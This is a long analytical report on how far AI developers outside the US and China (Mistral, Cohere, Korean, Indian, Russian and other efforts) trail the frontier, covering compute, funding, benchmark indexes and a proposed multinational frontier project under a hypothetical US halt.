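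South Korea's economy is less than half the size of Japan's, but its government plans to spend more than twice as much on one model in 2027 as Japan's government would spend in an average year of its reported plan. The rest of South Korea's technology budget is also growing, and President Lee Jae Myung has proposed about $16 billion for AI, chips and data centres in 2027 on top of the money for the model, according to *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). Japan's largest technology subsidies have gone to chip factories, including more than 1.7 trillion yen for Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make the most advanced processors at its factory in Hokkaido. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan could one day depend less on TSMC, though Rapidus, like TSMC, will need American tools and software.

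Neither country's spending is reflected in its models yet. None of the Korean and Japanese training runs estimated above used more than about an eighth of the computation estimated for Mistral Large 4, although Mistral had much less industrial funding. Mistral used 3,800 chips for one model, while the Korean and Japanese ministries divided theirs among competing teams. South Korea has decided to stop dividing its chips this way. Japan would stop only if the new company gets most of the money.

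Only the South Korean government is now trying to get near the frontier, and its target is the best Chinese models rather than the American ones. Chinese laboratories would keep improving their models during a US halt, so the Korean project would still have to catch up with them while depending on an American company for its chips.

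## Canada, India and smaller efforts

In October 2026 Canada's government agreed to invest in Cohere, the Toronto company that builds the country's best-known large models. South Korea has a similar plan to buy shares in a frontier AI developer next year. India lends subsidised chips to a dozen teams. Israel has excellent researchers, but many of them work for foreign companies. Russia trains large models even though American law forbids anyone to sell it the chips used to train them.

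### Cohere's small models

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez had helped invent the transformer as an intern at Google. The company at first competed with OpenAI in selling access to general-purpose models, but it now specialises in private deployment, in which customers run the model on their own machines or in a closed-off part of a cloud to keep control of their confidential data. According to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI*, Cohere has bet on smaller, custom models for businesses rather than "do-everything" frontier models.

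Private deployment works only if the model fits on machines the customer can afford. Command A+, released in May 2026, has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them for each token, according to Cohere. The Decoder reports that it runs on two H100s. The weights fit only when compressed. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 109 gigabytes, and two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory.

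Training a model of this design on 10 to 20 trillion tokens, as the Korean teams did with their first models, would take 1.5 to 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is at most about a seventh of the central estimate for Mistral Large 4.

Command A+ scores just under 37 on the Artificial Analysis index, close to Mistral Medium 3.5 and Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. Upstage's model got the same score in the Korean tournament, and Motif 3 scored ten points higher. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, so scores from different months may not be exactly comparable. Cohere improved most on the kind of work its customers want automated. Command A+ scored 85% on a test of customer-service agents for a telephone company, compared with 37% for its predecessor.

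Cohere (2026) released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and aimed the model at governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It had restricted its earlier large open-weight models to non-commercial use. The new licence suits customers who worry about losing access, because they can keep a copy whatever happens to Cohere. Nolan (2026) reports in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that Gomez had spent years preparing for the possibility that foreign governments would abruptly cut off frontier models, and the June order against Anthropic's models helped him make that case. Cohere has also published *North Mini Code*, a 30-billion-parameter programming model that needs little hardware.

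### Money from Canada and Germany

Cohere hopes to raise up to C$7 billion ($5 billion) in its current funding round, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. It has completed only the first stage, according to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026). The company would not say how much investors have committed, but its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first stage included "most of it". Bloomberg's lower valuation of $20.5 billion excludes the new money. Adding the full $5 billion brings it to $25.5 billion, which matches the C$35.7 billion figure and would make Cohere worth slightly more than Mistral.

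Cohere's revenue is smaller than Mistral's. 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million, while Mistral had already passed $400 million in February. Cohere says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September and its customer count rose twentyfold, to 300. That would mean it had only 15 customers a year earlier, so the count may cover just one kind of contract.

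Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, leads the round with about $600 million. The Canadian government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in stages. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs, and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. At the planned valuation, the government's money would buy about 4.5% of the company. Such a small stake gives Ottawa little voting control, so the conditions matter more. The incorporation requirement makes it harder for an American company to buy Cohere and bring it under a US halt.

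Schwarz also connects Cohere to Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg company that gave up competing in large models in 2024. The two companies announced a partnership in April 2026 and signed a merger agreement on 16 September that reportedly values the combined company at about $20 billion (Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The merged company will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and more than 1,000 employees, according to Cohere. Regulators still had to approve the deal when the companies signed it. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, reports that the deal was in its final steps on 29 October and describes Prime Minister Mark Carney's attempt to build an alliance of middle powers that depends less on the United States.

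Aleph Alpha would bring Cohere research staff and German government customers, but little recent experience of very large training runs. Schwarz can offer computing power through its cloud business, StackIT, and is building a data centre in Germany for 100,000 AI chips. Cohere would have to share that data centre with StackIT's other customers.

### Cohere's computing, and whether it wants the frontier

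Cohere rents much of its computing from American companies. One of them, Boost Run, has a five-year, $525.6 million contract to supply Cohere with dedicated chips, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. At the 2025 rental price, the contract would pay for about 3,000 GB300s, which would need more than a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. Another American company, CoreWeave, runs a data centre for Cohere in Cambridge, Ontario. In December 2024, the Canadian government promised up to C$240 million towards that project, the first large award from its sovereign compute programme.

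Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez said in November that the company struggles every day to get enough computing power and that supply is severely short (格隆汇, *Cohere CEO称获取算力仍困难重重 反驳AI基建过度之忧*, 2026). Cohere doesn't plan to design its own chips (Nichols, *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won't get into the business of making chips*, 2026), so it will continue to depend on other companies' designs. The chip designer Nvidia is one of its investors.

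The promised C$1.7 billion, about US$1.2 billion, would buy around 20,000 GB300s at the same price per chip as Mistral's cluster, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in two months. But Cohere has until 2030 to commit the money, and a cluster that arrives then will be much less useful unless the frontier has stopped advancing.

The new money may also change Cohere's goals. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* reports that the money will support an ambition to build frontier models, and the government expects "far more advanced models". The most expensive attempt to match today's frontier estimated above would cost $3.6 billion in rent, so the full $5 billion would cover it and leave some money for salaries. But Cohere would then have spent most of its capital on one year's computing, and its current customers chose it partly because its models are small.

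MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026) gives a better idea of how fast Cohere is likely to spend. If the $4 billion is in Canadian dollars and covers the years to 2030, Cohere would spend roughly $700 million a year on all research and development. The cheapest attempt to match today's frontier models would cost $1.2 billion in chip rental alone.

Until this year, I would have said that what Canada lacked most was the intent to build frontier models, because Cohere had chosen a different business. Now that Cohere's investors and the government want larger models, the main shortage is chips, especially chips that no American company controls.

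### Canada's public machines and institutes

The Canadian government launched a C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. It set aside up to C$700 million for companies' data centres, C$1 billion for public machines and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing. The 2025 budget added C$926 million over five years for large public AI infrastructure. That would buy about 11,000 GB300s at the price of Mistral's cluster.

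The capacity available to researchers by the end of 2025 was far smaller. Universities and institutes had installed roughly 1,500 to 2,000 H100s across about half a dozen sites. The largest group was 640 chips at Simon Fraser University, near Vancouver. Even if engineers could link all the sites, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take at least four years.

Canada is stronger in research talent. Since 2017 the federal government has funded three AI institutes: Vector in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton. Geoffrey Hinton helped found Vector, Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, works at Amii. The institutes train researchers and publish methods but don't build frontier models, and American companies hire many of the researchers they train. Hinton and Bengio signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence,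 so a Canadian laboratory that continued development during a US halt could expect opposition from two of the country's best-known AI scientists.

### India's subsidised chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion), around 44% of it for computing. The government first aimed for 10,000 chips and had signed up about 38,000 by late 2025. In February 2026 it promised another 20,000.

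The state subsidises the rental of these chips but doesn't own them. Indian cloud and data-centre companies, such as Yotta and E2E Networks, bid to supply them at an hourly price. Start-ups, universities and public bodies then apply to use them through a government portal, and the state pays up to 40% of the bill for approved projects. In 2025 the average price after subsidy was about ₹65 (75 US cents) an hour, roughly half what the same computing power cost in the 2025 rental survey.

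India's total of 38,000 includes all the chips that suppliers have offered, both fast and slow. Of the first 18,693, about 13,000 were H100s, and the rest included much weaker processors. If the average chip in the pool were as powerful as an H100, the pool would roughly match the cluster that Mistral is installing near Paris. But India's chips belong to many companies at many sites, and hundreds of projects share them.

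Developers of large models apply through a separate competition. The government had chosen twelve by September 2025 and gives them much larger blocks of chips, sometimes in return for shares in their companies.

### Sarvam and BharatGen

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, was the first winner. The government allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months, with a subsidy of about ₹99 crore ($11 million). Sarvam had built an earlier model on Mistral's weights, and critics asked why India should celebrate it. Sarvam used the government's chips to train new models from scratch and presented them in February 2026.

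The larger model, Sarvam-105B, has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, a little over a third of the figure for A.X K1.

All 4,096 chips could have done that in about five days at 40% utilisation. Over six months they could have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the central estimate for Mistral Large 4, so the number of chips can't have been the main limit on the model's size. Sarvam also trained a 30-billion-parameter model, generated data, ran experiments and did reinforcement learning, and the chips may have arrived in stages. It wanted models that are cheap to run in Indian languages, including over the telephone, and a much bigger model would have suited that purpose badly.

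BharatGen is a public project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. It covers all 22 of India's officially recognised languages, many of which have little text online, so the team also has to collect speech and documents. Its Param2 model, from February 2026, has 17 billion parameters. The government has awarded the project ₹989 crore, about $110 million, to scale up to a model with a trillion parameters. If BharatGen spent all of that on renting computing power at 2025 prices, it would almost cover the cost of one training run of 10²⁶ operations.

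Money is India's scarcest input. The mission's five-year budget is about the cost of the cheapest one-year attempt to match today's frontier, and the government divides it among many teams and purposes. Some influential Indians think this budget is enough. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, argued in 2024 that Silicon Valley should spend the billions on large models and India should put those models to use.

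India's largest data centres will do little to change this, because many of them are for American companies. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub at Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India two months later. OpenAI has agreed to take 100 megawatts of capacity from the Tata group, which may grow to a gigawatt. Indian law applies to these sites, and the government could try to requisition them in an emergency, but otherwise the American tenants decide what runs on them. Reliance, India's largest private company, is building its own gigawatt-scale site at Jamnagar. The site could give an Indian laboratory as many chips as it needed, but Reliance has so far shown more interest in selling AI services than in training a frontier model.

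### Israel

AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, was an early competitor to OpenAI. Its Jurassic-1 model of 2021 had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Jamba 1.5 Large, released in August 2024, has 398 billion parameters, of which 94 billion are active. Its hybrid design is similar to that of Falcon-H1, a later model from Abu Dhabi. The company then turned towards software for businesses. It had raised about $336 million by late 2023, not enough to rent 10,000 GB300s for a year. In December 2025 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Nvidia was negotiating to buy AI21, mainly for its roughly 200 employees.

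Safe Superintelligence has far more money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in 2024, and it had raised $3 billion by April 2025. It is an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and it had released no model by the end of 2025. Its Israeli staff could keep working under a halt that applied only on US soil, if they had computers outside the United States, but under a halt on US companies they would have to stop or find another employer. They could use some machines in Israel, where Nebius opened a site in 2025 with about 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips, roughly as much computing power as Mistral used for Large 4. The government subsidises part of the site's capacity for local researchers. Israel's main shortage is money for an independent developer, since its best researchers can earn more at American companies, many of which have laboratories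 in the country.

### Russia under sanctions

Russia is an example of AI development without legal access to American chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to the country, and Nvidia stopped selling there soon afterwards.

Two Russian companies had stocked up on A100 chips just in time. In November 2021 Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, had three supercomputers with about 3,800 A100s in total, and the state-controlled bank Sber had one with 792. Together, these chips have about as much computing power as 1,500 H100s. Yandex used 800 of its A100s for 65 days to train YaLM, a model with 100 billion parameters, and published the weights in June 2022.

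Sber has since trained much larger models. GigaChat 3 Ultra, which it released as an open-weight preview in November 2025, has 702 billion parameters, with 36 billion active. Sber says it trained the model from scratch, though the design follows DeepSeek's. Training it on 10 to 15 trillion tokens would take 2 to 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as A.X K1 took or somewhat more. Sber's 792 A100s would have needed eight months to a year for that, even without running any experiments, so Sber very probably used chips that reached Russia after the ban.

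Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server holds eight chips, so the shipments may have contained almost 8,900 chips. If all of them were H100s, they would have had about six times the computing power of the A100s that Yandex and Sber had bought legally. A single owner could have used them to perform 10²⁶ operations in 11 months. The Russian buyers named in the customs records were trading companies, and it is unclear who uses the servers now.

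Yandex has reduced its need for chips in other ways. In 2024 it published software that reduces the time chips spend waiting for one another, which it said could cut the number of processors needed for a training run by up to 20%. For YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, it started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 instead of random numbers. This produced a better model with less computation, but made Yandex dependent on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights.

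Russia has also lost staff. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 but kept its foreign data centres and more than a thousand employees, many of them engineers who had left Russia. The parent company is now Nebius, the Amsterdam cloud company that opened the Israeli site, and it can buy Nvidia's newest chips.

Chips are still Russia's scarcest input. Almost four years after the ban, Sber could train a model about as large as South Korea's, but neither Sber nor the South Korean developer had come near 10²⁶ operations. Smugglers could supply thousands of chips because companies in India and elsewhere could buy them legally and resell them. If Washington banned sales to every country at once, smugglers would have far fewer places to buy chips.

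## How far their models trail the leaders

Analysts compare models by giving them all the same tests and combining the scores. By this measure, Mistral's models are at least half a year behind the leading American ones, and those of most other developers are further behind.

### How the two main indexes work

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Version 5, introduced on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. The coding score, for example, combines two tests. In FrontierCode 2.0, the model changes real open-source software, and graders judge whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model completes tasks by typing commands. Tests with secret questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train their models on, make up 60% of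 the index.

AI models do some of the grading. For the largest office-work test, Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, so that no family of models marks only its own work, but all three companies are American. The index is also mostly English text.

Artificial Analysis replaces tests once models master them, and scores from different versions of the index are then not comparable. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this differently. It borrows a method from school examinations, where students who sat papers of different difficulty still need marks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

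expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope together, using many models' results on many tests. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

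Epoch AI put the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174 in November 2026. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a model 14 points behind would score about 50% where the leader scores 80%.

This index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so it may leave out models that few people test.

### Mistral Large 4 before and after October

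The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index in early October. Downing reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) that this was the best result from outside the United States and China, but that open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

Three weeks later, version 5 made the gap look much larger. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), twelve open models lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Two of the version 4.3 scores below, 55 and 46, are calculated from the gaps that Artificial Analysis and Le Fil IA reported.

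| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (US) | 58 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), weights published in November | 55 | 46 |
| Best models with published weights in October (China) | 46 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 38 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 4, released version | – | 26 |

Even Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36 on version 5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Opus 5.5 the day after version 5 appeared, so Large 4 is now more than 32 points behind the leader.

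The fall could mean that developers had tuned their open models to the old public tests, or that open models are worse at hard science, which counts for more in the new version. Artificial Analysis's results give some support to the second explanation, because the gaps between open and closed models were widest on two tests that are not secret: HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work on a computer.

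Large 4 fits that explanation. Raschka (2026) calculated that it scored 40.6 for office work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 would score about 60 for science.

Three more weeks of reinforcement learning before the release raised the index score by only one point. Mistral's reported gain of 13 percentage points on Terminal-Bench would account for the whole increase, since the test makes up a tenth of the index.

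Mistral presents the released model as the best open-weight model for coding, with a score of 19.7% on FrontierCode, compared with 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test with its own software, measured 28% for what appears to be an updated version of the DeepSeek model. On Terminal-Bench, Large 4 had the top score among open models, 41%, for six days, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 67%.

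Large 4 did better when people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. In tests by Surge, a company that supplies human graders, they preferred Large 4's code in 64% of comparisons with GLM-5.3, 64% with Kimi K3, and 22% with Claude Opus 5.5.

### The other countries' models

Few of the other developers have a score on the new version. By early November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery of model designs had one, and the announcement of version 5 includes no Korean, Emirati, Canadian, Japanese or Indian model. Their older scores are hard to compare with Mistral's. South Korea's Motif 3 scored 47 in August, and Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 in October. But Large 4 was then the best model from outside the United States and China, so Motif 3 would presumably have scored below 38 on the October version.

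For the other countries, the best evidence is which models developers compare their own with. The UAE's K2-V2, from December 2025, came close to a Chinese open model from April 2025 in its developers' own tests. The newer K2 Horizon is probably better. Japan's LLM-jp announced in December 2024 that its large model had surpassed OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had become famous two years earlier. India's Sarvam compared its 105-billion-parameter model mainly with open models of similar size.

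### From points to months

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so analysts often convert it into time. They take a model's score and find when a leading model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a leading model reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The index uses the same kind of statistics as Epoch AI's to keep one scale over time. On 3 December, the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows as it ages. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, compared with 93 on 3 December.

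Raschka gives no figure for Mistral, but his results can be used to estimate a minimum lag. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when it came out in July, so it matched what they could do in late March or April. The Large 4 preview scored below Kimi K3, which was Moonshot's best open model at the time. If the two models rank the same way on the Progress Index, Large 4 was at least five months behind at its preview in October, and at least seven months behind by early December unless the extra training took it past Kimi K3.

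A comparison with Amazon's model, Ergo, also suggests a lag of about six months or more. Mistral's Large 4 preview tied with Meta's open model, Muse Spark Open, on version 5, and Ergo is ahead of every other American open model, so Large 4 is very probably behind Ergo too. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reported in October that Mistral claimed to have the best open model built in the West. Given Ergo's results, that claim probably held for only about a month.

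Cohere's lag is longer. Its Command A+, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Haiku 4.5, a small model, never led the index, so the leaders had passed this level earlier. Command A+ was at least seven months behind at release and had fallen nearly 14 months behind by December.

Epoch AI's index gives similar results for open models in general. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model has on average been 8 points, or about four months, behind the best closed one. At the trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. The two estimates differ partly because the frontier advances in jumps. A new leading model widens the gap in points immediately, but the lag in months starts from zero for every score that model is the first to reach. Mistral trails the best open models,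 which are Chinese, so its lag should be longer than this average.

### Why the true gap may be larger or smaller

A single index can make a lag look shorter than it is. In June, Dborin (2026) wrote in *Prediction* that if the trend on the main Artificial Analysis index continued, open models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe this would happen, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of three months.

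Much of the apparent catching up came from coding tests, which developers care about most. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set of tests can't measure a gap over several years. Once the leaders approach full marks on a test, followers can close the gap there without catching up in general.

The lag also depends on the skill. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mistral reports that Large 4 beat every other model on one cybersecurity test, but Maier points out that several leading closed models scored near zero on it because they refused the task.

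Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models on long tasks, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, such as Anthropic's from November, so they understate the American lead.

Test scores also make the followers look weaker than they are. Cohere and NTT keep their models small because their customers want to run them on a few chips, so a low score partly reflects a business decision. The English tests don't measure ability in the Korean, Arabic or Indian languages that many of these models were built for.

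The leaders' scores also depend on how long their models are allowed to reason. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting, which costs about $10 a task, and 35 at its lowest, which costs about $1. Most of its 32-point lead over Large 4 therefore comes from longer reasoning, though it still leads by nine points at its lowest setting.

### Is the American lead "not extremely large"?

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, used those words in September. On 8 October he told French radio that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026). Saillofest noted that Mensch had made a series of such statements in the weeks before the launch (*Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, 2026).

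If Mensch meant that Large 4 is as capable as American models were some months ago, he was nearly right, although "a few" months understates a lag of at least five. To catch up, Mistral would have to improve faster than the leaders for long enough to close the gap.

Mistral did improve quickly this year. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* lists a score of 9 for its previous flagship, Large 3, probably on the October version of the index, where Large 4 scored 38. But Large 3 couldn't reason before answering, and Mistral can gain from adding that ability only once. Large 4 would have needed another 20 points on that version to match Opus 5.5. I see little in the results since then to suggest that Mistral will catch up within a few months while the Americans keep improving.

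### How much of the progress is borrowed

A developer can reach a given score more cheaply by using other developers' models. The most direct way is to start from published weights, as Rakuten did with DeepSeek-V3 and Yandex with Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Most of the resulting model's general ability comes from the original developer, so its score is poor evidence of what Rakuten or Yandex could train alone.

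Another way is distillation, which means training on text that a stronger model has written. The developer gives the stronger model many problems, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much easier than discovering how to solve the problems through reinforcement learning. SK Telecom generated part of its training data with stronger open models, and the UAE's K2 team used a small Mistral model to write questions and answers.

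Distillation can also spread American progress to other countries through Chinese models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, a Korean team that trains on a Chinese model's answers may be learning partly from Claude.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, with what it calls a "clear lineage", but this doesn't rule out training on text from other models. Mistral has also learned from published designs, and Large 3 had nearly the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3.

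Nobody has measured how much of the followers' scores comes from training on text generated by other developers' models. A developer would have to train the same model twice, once without any such text. That text would be hard to filter out because even ordinary web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text. SK Telecom credits A.X K2's large improvement over A.X K1 to better data, some of which other developers' models generated, so that text may explain part of the improvement.

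### What a US halt would remove and what it would leave

A halt would end the supply of new American open-weight models, such as Ergo, and of better American models to learn from. Existing weights and published methods and datasets would remain available. Unless the halt came with a supply cut, foreign developers could keep using the American models already on sale, so they could still learn from models at the level of Fable 5.2, which is well above their own.

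Most of the open weights that others build on come from China, so they would keep improving. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important open-weight releases, and all four from 2026 are Chinese: three GLM models from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot. Chinese progress might slow if it depends heavily on American models, but Chinese labs also do a great deal of original work.

Borrowing helps a developer most while it is behind. A developer six months behind can copy methods that already work and learn from better models' answers. If American development halted, a follower would have less to copy as it approached the last American models, and would have to find improvements through its own experiments. A steady six-month lag today is therefore weak evidence that Mistral would match those models within six months of a halt, and weaker evidence that it could then keep improving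 at the pace American developers had set.

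## Whether several countries could build a frontier model together

A developer in Paris or Seoul that had caught up with the last American models would need a large research programme of its own to keep improving. No single country outside the United States and China has the compute for such a programme, but several countries together might. Abecassis and colleagues make the fullest case for trying in a blueprint published at Oxford in November 2025. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to India's government.

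### The blueprint

The partnership would consist of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computers but not enough of each to sustain frontier development alone. Abecassis and colleagues don't list the members, but they imagine a group of founders, with other countries joining on looser terms, for example as research partners.

They compare the partnership with three other ways to get frontier AI. A country can buy access to closed models, but the supplier can cut it off. It can use open-weight models, but these lag behind, and security agencies may stop developers from publishing the most capable ones. Or it can back a national company, which duplicates its neighbours' data centres and still falls short. In their table, only the partnership does well on capability, independence and cost. However, the ratings are their own, and the capability rating assumes that the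 project succeeds.

The economic argument is sound because training is a fixed cost. Ten equal partners would each pay a tenth of it and then pay for their own inference. The members could share pretraining and leave post-training and applications to their own companies. The blueprint leaves the founders to decide whether to license the finished model, run it centrally or publish its weights.

Abecassis and colleagues want a joint project to have fewer core sites than member countries, so that the best researchers work together. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and could receive rights in proportion to what they gave. Governments would oversee the project, but its leaders could make decisions without waiting for every member to agree. Since the project could not outspend American companies, it would concentrate on new methods and reliability.

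The blueprint's cost forecasts start from xAI's spending on Grok 3 and Grok 4 and assume that past growth continues. The blueprint also estimates that the infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is plausible for a programme lasting several years.

### The 87 researchers

The blueprint's best-known figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues used the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025.

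A researcher who was born in France and has spent twenty years at Google in California therefore counts. The figure doesn't show how many of the 87 work abroad now or would move. It also includes people from every country other than the United States and China, whether or not that country would plausibly join. Citations accumulate over a career, so the list favours senior academics over the engineers who carried out last year's largest training runs, many of whom publish little because their employers keep the methods secret.

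Only 13 of the 100 people in the count came from the United States or China and also work in one of them. American AI depends heavily on immigrants, some of whom might leave if a halt ended their work. But a new project would have to recruit many of them at once. The blueprint itself suggests that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite ample compute and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

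### Public machines that are running now

The EU and 38 participating states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC JU. JUPITER in Jülich, western Germany, is Europe's largest public AI machine, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). JUPITER alone could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months at 40% utilisation, if it did nothing else.

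The largest public machines in Europe and Japan have roughly this much computing power:

| Machine | Location | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 24,000 |
| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | 10,000 |
| ABCI 3.0 | near Tokyo, Japan | 6,100 |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, Britain | 5,400 |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | 4,500 |
| Leonardo, without its recent upgrade | Bologna, Italy | 4,500 |
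| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | 4,500 |

Together they have about 59,000 chips. If engineers could link them perfectly and use them for nothing else, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks. The smallest plausible attempt to match today's frontier would need about 90,000 chips for a year, and advancing the frontier takes around a million.

Smaller machines would add little. According to Requena's *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France beyond Exascale* (2025), a French national centre near Paris had more than 3,800 Nvidia chips in 2025, but many were old. The EU also has a €2.6 billion programme of 19 AI Factories covering 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). Several of these factories are built around machines in the table, so adding them separately would count the same chips twice.

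Two more large machines are on order. The French machine, Alice Recoque, will be operational by the end of 2027, according to GENCI's *Alice Recoque*, although the blueprint gave 2026. EuroHPC JU listed it as already deployed in a July press release, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) again gives 2027. The machine and its maintenance cost €355 million, half from EuroHPC JU and half from France, the Netherlands and Greece (EuroHPC JU, 2025). EuroHPC JU and six countries ordered the other machine, LUMI-AI in Finland, in August for €388 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*).

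The two budgets would buy about 14,000 GB300s at the price per chip of Mistral's cluster near Paris. Mistral is installing roughly that many by itself. It needs its chips only for AI, while Alice Recoque must also run scientific simulations.

### The gigafactories

The European Commission's plan for "AI gigafactories" is much larger. Ursula von der Leyen announced it in February 2025, and on 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven sites. Companies would build and run them, and governments would pay for part of the computing time.

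| | Medium sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum at full size | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that each site would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. But EuroHPC JU counts chips in H100-equivalents, so about 40,000 GB300s would be enough for a large site. A medium site could open with 10,000, fewer than Mistral's planned cluster.

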